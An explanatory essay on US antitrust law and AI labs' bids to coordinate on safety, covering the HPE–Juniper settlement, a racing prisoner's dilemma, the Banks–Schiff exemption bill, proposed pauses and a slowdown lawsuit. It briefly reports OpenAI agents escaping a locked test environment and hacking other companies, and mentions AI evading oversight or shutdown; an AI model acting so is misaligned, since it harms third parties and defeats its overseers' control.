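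These results support the claim that market power leads to more political spending, but they do not show that the spending buys lenient treatment. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that companies lobbied more before a merger to get it approved, perhaps because the antitrust agencies did not scrutinise most of the deals. They also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between concentration and lobbying across industries.

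*Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) provides more direct evidence from mergers between listed US companies from 1998 to 2010 that were large enough to require antitrust review. Some of the companies had their headquarters in the state or district of a member of the congressional committees that oversee the antitrust agencies. For the mergers most likely to harm competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in the seniority of the buyer's representative raised the chance of early clearance by 12.1 per cent and shortened reviews by 5.8 days.

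To check whether powerful politicians simply represent places with more successful companies, Mehta and colleagues looked at other powerful committees with no authority over antitrust and found no such effect. They also found that outcomes changed when committee members were replaced for reasons probably unrelated to any merger. Buyers' lobbying rose by 46 per cent from the year before a merger to the year of the merger, unlike in the broader sample that Cowgill and colleagues used. The published version, *The politics of M&A antitrust* (2020), attributes the politicians' behaviour to voters' interests and ideology as well as special interests, so lobbying explains only part of it.

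### The HPE–Juniper settlement

A company can appeal to the superiors of the officials who normally handle a merger, as a recent case shows. This account draws mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). In 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies ranked second and third, behind Cisco, in the US market for business wireless networks. The government's expert calculated that the deal would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 343 points, to 3,874, far above the agencies' thresholds. The Justice Department sued to block the deal in January 2025.

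That month HPE hired three lobbyists with ties to the Trump administration. Lawyers in the department's Antitrust Division rejected HPE's offer to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor, because they wanted a sale that included Juniper's wireless business. HPE then appealed to senior officials outside the division, who settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. HPE had to license the software and sell Instant On, a small-business product line with about 0.1 per cent of the market. The department later cited insubordination when it dismissed two senior division officials who had objected.

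A group of states intervened and obtained internal documents and testimony. The judge found that HPE had not disclosed contacts with intelligence and defence officials, although the Tunney Act required it to. That law, passed in 1974 after a scandal over a Nixon-era merger settlement, makes a judge decide whether such settlements are in the public interest. He nevertheless approved the settlement in August 2026. The law did not let him reject it solely because of how the parties had reached it. If he had refused, the Justice Department could have dropped the case and left the public with no remedy.

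The case is strong evidence that a well-connected company can bypass the division's lawyers. How much the public lost is less clear, because the government might have lost at trial. The merged company would have had about 27 per cent of the market, below the 30 per cent at which the Supreme Court has presumed a merger illegal, and the division's staff may originally have advised against suing. HPE said it appealed because the division kept changing its position and was ignoring the merger's benefits for national security. AI companies could make the national security argument more easily than a maker of office networks can.

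Some think the problem is wider than one merger. In the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts said the Tunney Act may no longer be able to police Justice Department settlements. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation quoted in Techdirt's *WSJ* (2026) reported that current and former antitrust officials believed political ties were deciding some merger cases. If the officials are right, a company may not need a change in the law to get relaxed enforcement.

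### The safety motive

An AI firm could want relief from antitrust law even if it expected no extra profit. Suppose two labs each earn 10 if they develop AI at the same pace. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns 16 and the other earns 2. Each lab that races also creates a risk of disaster that costs each lab an average of 5. If both race, each gets 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, whereas if both slow down, each keeps 10.

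Each lab is nevertheless better off racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings it 11 instead of 10 if the other slows down, and 0 instead of −3 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a worse result for both than if they had cooperated. An enforceable agreement to slow down would make both better off.

A price cartel has the same structure. In the earlier example, two firms agree to sell 20 units each. If one secretly sells 30, it earns 900 and its partner's profit falls to 600.

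| What the two firms do | Profit in the price example | Payoff in the safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 800 each | 10 each |
| One breaks it | 900 for the one that breaks it, 600 for the other | 11 for the one that breaks it, −3 for the other |
| Both compete | 711 each | 0 each |

In both cases, the firms need a promise that each can trust the other to keep. The price cartel costs customers 622, while a slowdown reduces the risk to the public. But a slowdown could also make models worse or more expensive than they would have been, so a real agreement might both harm customers and reduce the public's risk.

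More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories say no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told White House officials that development needs to slow as models become more capable. Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, but Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

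Recent events give the companies reason to worry, though these statements could still be self-serving. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Such an incident gives a company a reason to want a slower race apart from any hidden commercial motive.

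The companies may not need an antitrust exemption to escape this dilemma, though. A law requiring every lab to slow down would also solve it, without a private agreement. And if the companies think the danger is greater, they may need less help. Suppose each lab that races lowers both labs' payoffs by 7 instead of 5. If one lab slows down, the other now gets 9 by racing and 10 by slowing down too, so neither wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other. The labs would then need a way to check on each other more than a way to punish cheating.

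### Why the motives are hard to separate

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that outsiders can neutrally interpret Amodei's case for slowing down, because those who trust him will see responsible leadership and those who don't will see marketing. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

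Karpf's example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at each frontier lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. He argues that evaluators who earned far less than the lab's staff would eventually want jobs there, and that they would not be independent if the industry paid them well. He compares the plan to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

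This is a good argument against letting the industry supervise itself. The stock market listing is weaker evidence of Amodei's priorities, because in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that sincerely fears the race still races and needs money to keep up. We would expect both a worried company and an indifferent one to raise capital, and a company's decision to keep racing does not prove that its warnings are insincere.

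### Why an AI firm might want stricter enforcement too

Some AI firms want tougher enforcement against Google, Microsoft or Apple but more freedom for themselves. These positions are consistent because a company can be an incumbent in one market and an entrant in another. In the earlier example, the entrant would gain 711 from a law that kept the market open, and the incumbent would lose 889.

OpenAI leads in consumer chatbots but relies on Microsoft's cloud and on Apple's and Google's phones. Anthropic relies partly on Google's cloud while competing with Gemini. Both would benefit if antitrust authorities stopped larger companies from favouring their own AI products.

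A company can also sincerely believe that competition is good in phones and dangerous in frontier research. Its position is harder to defend on safety grounds if it wants strict rules wherever it is the challenger and lenient ones wherever it leads, including in markets with no plausible connection to safety.

### What would tell the motives apart?

Nobody can observe a motive, but the two motives predict different choices about what relief to seek and how to use it.

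| Choice | More likely if profit comes first | More likely if safety comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the relief | Covers prices, customers or mergers | Covers only safety measures and the pace of development |
| Who faces the limits | Smaller rivals and open-weight developers | The most capable models, including the firm's own |
| A slowdown set by law | Prefers a private agreement | Accepts the law instead |
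| Monitoring | The companies monitor one another in private | Outsiders can inspect and publish |
| Savings on research | Go to shareholders or to serving more customers | Go largely to safety work |

A company that cares only about profit could still imitate some of these choices. It gives up little by asking for narrow relief if it hopes to widen the relief later, or by promising to accept a legal slowdown while Congress seems unlikely to pass one. Behaviour is better evidence of a company's motives when it requires a sacrifice now. OpenAI's pause in training after the hacking incident probably did, although the company also had its reputation and possible lawsuits to consider. Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. This commitment will be a greater sacrifice, and better evidence, if the evaluators can publish findings that the company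 dislikes.

Once an agreement was in force, it would look more like a cartel if developers' margins rose and the money they saved on research did not go into safety, and less like one if they slowed their research but their prices kept falling with the cost of running models. The leader's response to a rival catching up would be especially informative, because a leader that mainly wanted safety would keep to the limits as its advantage shrank, as long as its rivals did too.

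## What have AI companies asked for, and how has Washington answered?

AI companies have asked Washington for legal protection to share information about threats, such as the accounts a foreign lab uses to copy their models, and to set common safety standards, such as a test that every model must pass before release. Anthropic has also asked for permission for companies to agree on pacing, which means slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts does almost no harm to honest customers, but a pacing agreement would delay products that customers want, which makes it the closest of the three to a cartel's limit on output.

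### Early requests for guidance

In 2023 Anthropic called on regulators to issue guidance on how AI companies could coordinate on safety under existing antitrust law. This was a modest request, because guidance explains the law without changing it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in Just Security, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also suggested that antitrust concerns stop them from working together on security. The article is not a neutral source, because its writers drafted a legislative proposal in 2025 and advised the sponsors of the bill that followed.

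The obstacle they describe is mostly delay and caution. An engineer who finds that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent may suspect a rival's model has the same flaw. Before the engineer can call the rival, company lawyers must decide whether the call is legal, which depends on the facts of each case. The lawyers could ask the government, but an answer often takes months. Just Security also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries keep the companies apart, so better guidance might produce less cooperation than its supporters hope.

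Washington first relaxed enforcement of consumer protection law rather than antitrust law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, and of past FTC orders, to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC enforces both kinds of law. As one result of the review, in December 2025 it cancelled a consumer protection order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. The plan may have helped individual companies, but it gave them no new protection for agreements with one another.

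In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new collaboration guidelines. Several research groups that seldom agree on regulation, including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, urged the agencies to cover AI safety. The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its case for legislation.

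### How copying became an antitrust problem

Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of another company's model, gave the companies a more urgent reason to ask for antitrust relief. Suppose three developers each investigate any customer that sends more than a million requests a week. A lab that wants 2.4 million answers can send 800,000 requests to each developer without triggering an investigation. The developers could catch it by comparing network addresses, patterns of behaviour, or prompts scrambled so that only matches were visible.

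Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust law had made the members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models had shrunk less, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Raschka's measurements show no steady trend in the lag of open-weight models, so the size of the decline seems to depend on the test.

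Sharing warnings may not be enough to stop copying. Anthropic at first offered Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A limited release can delay distillation, but a copier needs access to only one of several comparable models, so all their developers would have to limit access together. Just Security acknowledges that such an agreement could resemble a restriction on output, which may be illegal under the per se rule.

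Companies that start by asking to compare suspicious accounts can therefore end up asking to limit supply. They would also benefit from that limit, because open-weight models built partly by distillation hold down the prices that leading developers can charge. White House official Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

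On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill that would protect both the sharing of information and the coordinated delay of AI models. Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies only to six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a body one of them controls, steals, distils, builds or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
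- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health;
- AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down;
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms;
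- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The list does not include unemployment. It also leaves out ordinary copying by an American start-up that wants to sell a cheaper legal assistant, unless the copying creates one of the listed dangers.

The bill has two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about a listed risk, where assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a listed risk. Before starting such a delay, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the planned restriction.

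Both exemptions require an "exclusive purpose", but the bill allows another purpose if it accounts for no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. Two developers that postponed a model for 90 days to study whether it can evade shutdown could still qualify, even if the delay happened to save each of them money. They probably could not qualify if internal emails showed that their finance departments had proposed the delay to cut costs.

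If a customer or the government sued a company, the company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill allows. If it failed, it would face the usual penalties, including triple damages in private suits. The bill uses the 2015 cybersecurity act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The bill could therefore protect companies from some state claims, which agency guidance cannot do.

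The table applies the bill's text to some examples.

| What the companies do | Would the bill exempt it? |
|---|---|
| Three developers compare signs that a Chinese lab is distilling their models | Yes, if the distillation seriously threatens national security and they use the information only for security |
| Two developers design a common test for help with biological weapons and share the results | Yes, if they use the results only for security |
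| They agree not to release a model that fails the test | Yes, if they notify the Justice Department first |
| They agree to keep prices level during a delay | No, and the price agreement could cost them the exemption for the delay |
| A leading developer buys a rival | Almost certainly not, because the purchase would also bring it customers, staff and profit |
| A developer signs an exclusive contract for a supplier's chips | Almost certainly not, because the contract would also give it a commercial advantage |

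The bill is therefore of little use to a company that wants to buy competitors or lock up supplies. It gives more room to agreements to slow down development. The exemption for sharing information expressly does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or monopolization, but the exemption for delays has no such statement. Suppose two developers agree that only one of them will train models for biology, so that fewer companies handle dangerous data. Dividing a market is normally illegal per se, but the developers could argue that their agreement was a limit on development with an exclusive safety purpose.

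Under the bill, a court would also judge an agreement by its purpose without weighing the harm it does. The court would not consider whether a three-month delay would have worked as well as a twelve-month one, whereas Article 101(3) of the EU treaty allows only restrictions that are necessary to an agreement's aims. The Attorney General could still seek to stop a genuine safety agreement, but would have to show that it would probably increase the listed risks overall, perhaps by giving Chinese developers time to catch up, and not just that it would harm customers.

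The bill also doesn't set a waiting period after the notice, require the department's approval, or limit how long a delay can last. The department would have to keep the notice secret from the public, so customers might not learn why a model was late or which companies had agreed to hold it back. Just Security calls abuse "highly unlikely" because the companies carry the burden of proof. That burden should deter a crude cartel, but it would do less to deter companies that sincerely wanted more safety and also preferred a longer delay than the public needed.

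### The attempt to use the defence bill

Ten days before introducing the bill, Schiff and Banks filed a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it almost every year. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), was narrower in one respect. It protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the later bill protects the agreement itself. Under the amendment, two developers could have told each other about their plans to wait, but it was less clear that they could have made a binding promise to do so.

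The senators' revisions also narrowed some of the listed risks. The bill drops the amendment's reference to harm to "national economic security" when AI disrupts critical infrastructure. For self-improving AI, it requires a "substantial" risk, where the amendment required only a "reasonable" one. But the bill adds distillation to the list of what a hostile country might do, which protects American developers against a commercial problem as well as a security threat.

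Senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Her mid-September headline uses the word "sought", which suggests that the exemption was no longer in the bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still considering additions on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, so an exemption could in principle return in the final text, but none had become law by then.

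### Anthropic's request for a slower pace

In June 2026, Anthropic moved towards asking for slower AI development. An essay from its Anthropic Institute discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Felstead notes that it ends with a call for a slowdown. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July were not speaking for their companies. They complained that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to slow progress across the frontier (Fortune, 2026).

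On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that AI has sped up its own development since the summer. He also cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems, and worries that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

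The plan has three steps. First, each developer would embed outside evaluators, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law matters mainly to the second step. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". That support could mean anything from a business review letter to a new statute. The Reuters report *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) more specifically describes a request for an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together.

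The Banks–Schiff bill could cover part of what Amodei wants. Developers worried about losing control of a new model could name that risk in their notice and agree to train its successor more slowly. But Amodei also lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, and a slowdown to protect jobs would fall outside the bill. A general limit on the pace of progress might not qualify either, unless the companies could connect it to a specific danger listed in the bill.

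Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read this as an admission that Anthropic wants to keep its lead while everyone slows down. But a worried company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the proposal, according to Karpf. Within days of their responses, a lawsuit accused both their companies, along with Anthropic and Google, of having already made an illegal agreement, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

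### Officials support sharing but not slowing

The administration has been friendlier to requests about distillation than to requests about pace. In April 2026 it promised to help private companies coordinate against distillation attacks. American companies and the government share an interest in stopping these attacks because copying helps Chinese competitors. Sharing account details also does not require any company to sell less.

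The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave the first public sign of the administration's view of pacing on 15 September, at an event at Georgetown University. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, the regulations would protect the leading companies by creating barriers to entry. Ferguson described this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the president sets AI policy. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* interprets his remarks as doubt about the companies' sincerity.

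The earlier pricing example supports Ferguson's concern about combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. When two firms colluded and a third stayed outside, the two earned less than they would have by competing, so an exemption alone would be worthless to them. If regulation shut out the third firm, an exemption would let the other two raise their profits from 711 to 800 each.

Yet a company that cared only about safety might also ask for both. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would do little to reduce danger if a third developer kept going at full speed, so the two companies would also want rules that bound it. The combination is a good reason to examine the details of a request, but it is not enough to establish the motive.

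The administration has also described the AI companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to a headline in Law360. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Law360 describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad, while the Banks–Schiff bill covers only listed risks. An exemption could cover mergers or exclusive deals if Congress wrote it loosely enough. The companies have not asked for that in any of their specific public proposals, and they say they want to cooperate on safety and pace.

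### Slowing down by government order

While officials were rejecting a private slowdown, they were already delaying some models. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. According to Fortune, the administration made these decisions with few rules and little transparency. These cases show that the government can slow a release without letting competitors make agreements, but when it decides case by case, companies have little idea how to avoid the next delay.

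An executive order also asked developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. A developer that offered 90 days while its rivals offered 30 would delay its release by two extra months. If all of them offered 90 days, none would fall behind, but they would need an agreement to ensure this. The government could remove that need by requiring 90 days from everyone.

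On 29 September the administration published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with advocating industry-wide measures similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. That part of his plan least needed antitrust relief, since each company can admit evaluators on its own. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small move towards his third step.

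Amodei's November essay puts more weight on legislation. He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. Developers would need no antitrust exemption to obey limits set by law. His willingness to accept legal limits is some evidence that he wants more than permission for a private agreement, although a company can also hope to shape the law in its favour. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily, which is harder to explain as mere lobbying.

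On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the idea of an agreement. They proposed that AI labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If competing labs set such a limit themselves, they would be agreeing on how good their products could be, and customers could challenge that agreement in court.

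## Would an agreement to slow AI development be illegal without an exemption?

An agreement between competing developers to slow down would probably be illegal if no law required it. US courts usually treat a promise between rivals to limit supply as illegal per se, and safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. Other kinds of joint safety work carry much less risk. The legal risk rises from sharing warnings about attacks, to testing one another's models, to agreeing on a test that every model must pass before release, to agreeing on a limit to how fast models improve. Most of the relevant law comes from older cases about other industries.

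### Sharing security threats

Suppose a developer finds 200 accounts that seem to be distilling its model and sends the list to two rivals, which look for the same pattern. The three have an agreement because they have arranged to exchange information, but such exchanges are not illegal per se. In a 1978 case about plasterboard makers, the Supreme Court said that the effect of such exchanges on competition depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the kind of information shared.

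Because there are so few frontier developers, sharing information carries more antitrust risk for them. They can offset this risk by leaving prices, sales and product plans out of what they share, and by disguising customers' names. Each developer should also decide for itself whether to block an account, since a joint decision to cut off a customer could be an illegal boycott. A court can weigh the benefits of sharing, because customers get a more secure product.

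The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. That statement is still in force, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, argues that it suits technical details such as network addresses better than newer problems like poisoned training data and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nonetheless begun exchanging information about distillation while unsure how much the law allowed.

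Security cooperation can also harm companies that are left out. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Singh, writing in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket in April 2026, warned that the project could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before smaller browser makers could secure theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked. Singh argues that a court might treat this as a joint refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se.

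The legal risk depends on who chose the members. A supplier can usually pick its own customers, so a rival would struggle to challenge a choice Anthropic made alone. The risk would be much greater if Google or CrowdStrike had helped keep competitors out. Singh proposes a business review letter that limits what the members exchange, how long they have exclusive access and what they use the model for. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department quickly issued several such letters to companies supplying medical equipment.

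### Testing one another's models

Developers have already done some joint testing without an exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier but also give competitors information about upcoming models. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic's next model was three months away and weak at coding, it could postpone its own coding model without fear of losing customers. An outside tester could reduce that risk by reporting only the safety results.

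A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to joint testing. If four developers each planned to spend $10 million building the same test, a shared one would save $30 million without limiting what any of them sold. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for many research ventures. But Felstead points out that it covers people "making or performing a contract", so it may not help two engineers who compare results over the phone. Felstead thinks most joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive a lawsuit, and that companies hold back because they fear being sued.

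### Can safety justify less competition?

The main obstacle to more ambitious agreements is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on buildings and bridges, which would endanger the public.

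The trial judge never decided whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't matter. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not escape the Sherman Act by showing that competition was harmful in its industry. The justices called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the act, and said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing it.

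If an AI developer defended a slowdown on the grounds that a race would produce dangerous models, it would be making the engineers' argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any sale. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The risks differ mainly in scale, and the 1978 decision contains no exception for sufficiently large dangers.

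The decision does leave room for some safety agreements. The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, for example by preventing deception. Developers could therefore argue that a shared safety test helps customers compare models, or makes a hospital confident enough to buy one. The rule of reason allows them to claim that their agreement improves the market in this way. This argument works for testing and labelling models, but not for a promise to improve them more slowly.

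### A common release standard

Suppose four developers adopt a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and promise not to release any model that fails. Safety standards of this kind are common, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason because they can help buyers and make products work together. They can also shut out competitors.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that a national fire safety code would start to allow plastic ones. They paid for 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued and won. The Supreme Court said private standards can have large benefits if the process is based on expert judgement and keeps members with a financial interest from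 biasing it.

AI developers could fail that requirement by setting a pass mark that only the leader's model reached, or by banning open weights without evidence that they were dangerous. Their legal risk would be lower if independent experts wrote the test, outsiders could comment on it, and a developer that failed could fix its model and try again the next week.

It also matters whether the standard is binding. In a 1988 case about oil-drilling equipment, a federal appeals court held that an industry body does not break the law merely by declining to approve a product, as long as buyers remain free to ignore its opinion. By analogy, developers could publish a test and every model's score, and leave each company to decide what to release. A promise not to release a failing model is riskier because it removes that choice. The developers would say they were only keeping defective products off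 the market, but a customer could reply that they had agreed to restrict supply.

The 1993 research act gives standards bodies some protection, but only if they develop voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. A private meeting of four developers would not qualify. The protection covers the body and not the companies that take part in it.

### A shared limit on capability growth

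The riskiest of the four agreements is a limit on how fast models improve. If the same developers agreed that none would improve its best model by more than 10 points a quarter on some index, each could still sell as much as it liked at any price. But they would have stopped competing to build better models, which is the main way frontier developers compete. Felstead considers a coordinated pause the form of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns, because a court could regard it as an agreement to limit output.

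The companies' legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. In the 2025 paper, Felstead analyses four versions of a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, a pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and ends once the model's developer has adequate safeguards.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
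| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Medium to high, because one developer's failure stops the others' work |
| Pausing agreement | The developers promise one another to pause | High, with a serious chance that the per se rule applies |
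| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation orders the pause | None from obeying it |

The arrangements most likely to work are also the easiest to challenge. A developer will not stop unless it can trust the others to stop too, so it wants written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Written records of these terms would show a court that the companies had an agreement and what it required.

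The companies could still try to avoid the per se rule. Courts hesitate to apply it to unfamiliar arrangements, and ordinary cartels don't publicly ask for outside inspectors. The Supreme Court also used the rule of reason in a 1984 case about televised college football, because sports teams cannot play without agreeing on some rules. The argument from sports is weaker for AI, since developers have sold frontier models for years without limiting one another's progress.

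Even if the companies won this point, they might still lose the case. Under the rule of reason they would need to show a benefit to competition, and *Professional Engineers* prevents them from arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. They could argue that slower development would produce a better product because the model would be more reliable. A plaintiff would answer that any developer can take more time on its own if customers prefer reliability to speed.

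### The carmakers who delayed pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of having conspired since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce air pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on the devices without charging royalties, which they presented as a way to spread useful technology. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none would try to get ahead of the others.

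According to the complaint, the carmakers could have fitted a device that captures engine fumes to all new cars in the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963. They also allegedly agreed to tell California that devices to clean exhaust gases would not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

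The companies settled later that year, before trial, without admitting anything. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and agreed to license their patents free of charge. The settlement also restricted their exchange of technical secrets and their joint statements to regulators. It therefore set no precedent on whether the per se rule covers an agreement to delay innovation, but the lawsuit shows that the government was willing to treat one as an antitrust violation even without price fixing.

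Unlike the carmakers, who delayed a safety improvement, AI developers who agreed to slow down would be delaying a product they considered unsafe. That makes their motives look better, but the difference carries little legal weight under *Professional Engineers*. The carmakers' case also shows the risk of relying on companies' own estimates of how long safety work takes, because the carmakers found they could move faster once an outside supplier was ready to replace them.

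### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first prominent lawsuit over an AI slowdown on 18 September 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs seek triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

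The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the same day as acceptance. They cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they argue that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky and went ahead anyway.

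An exchange of public statements can be enough to prove an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to make other cinemas charge higher prices. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another. But the distributors had changed their contracts in a way that made little sense unless the others did the same. Since *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an agreement and not just to companies independently doing or saying similar things.

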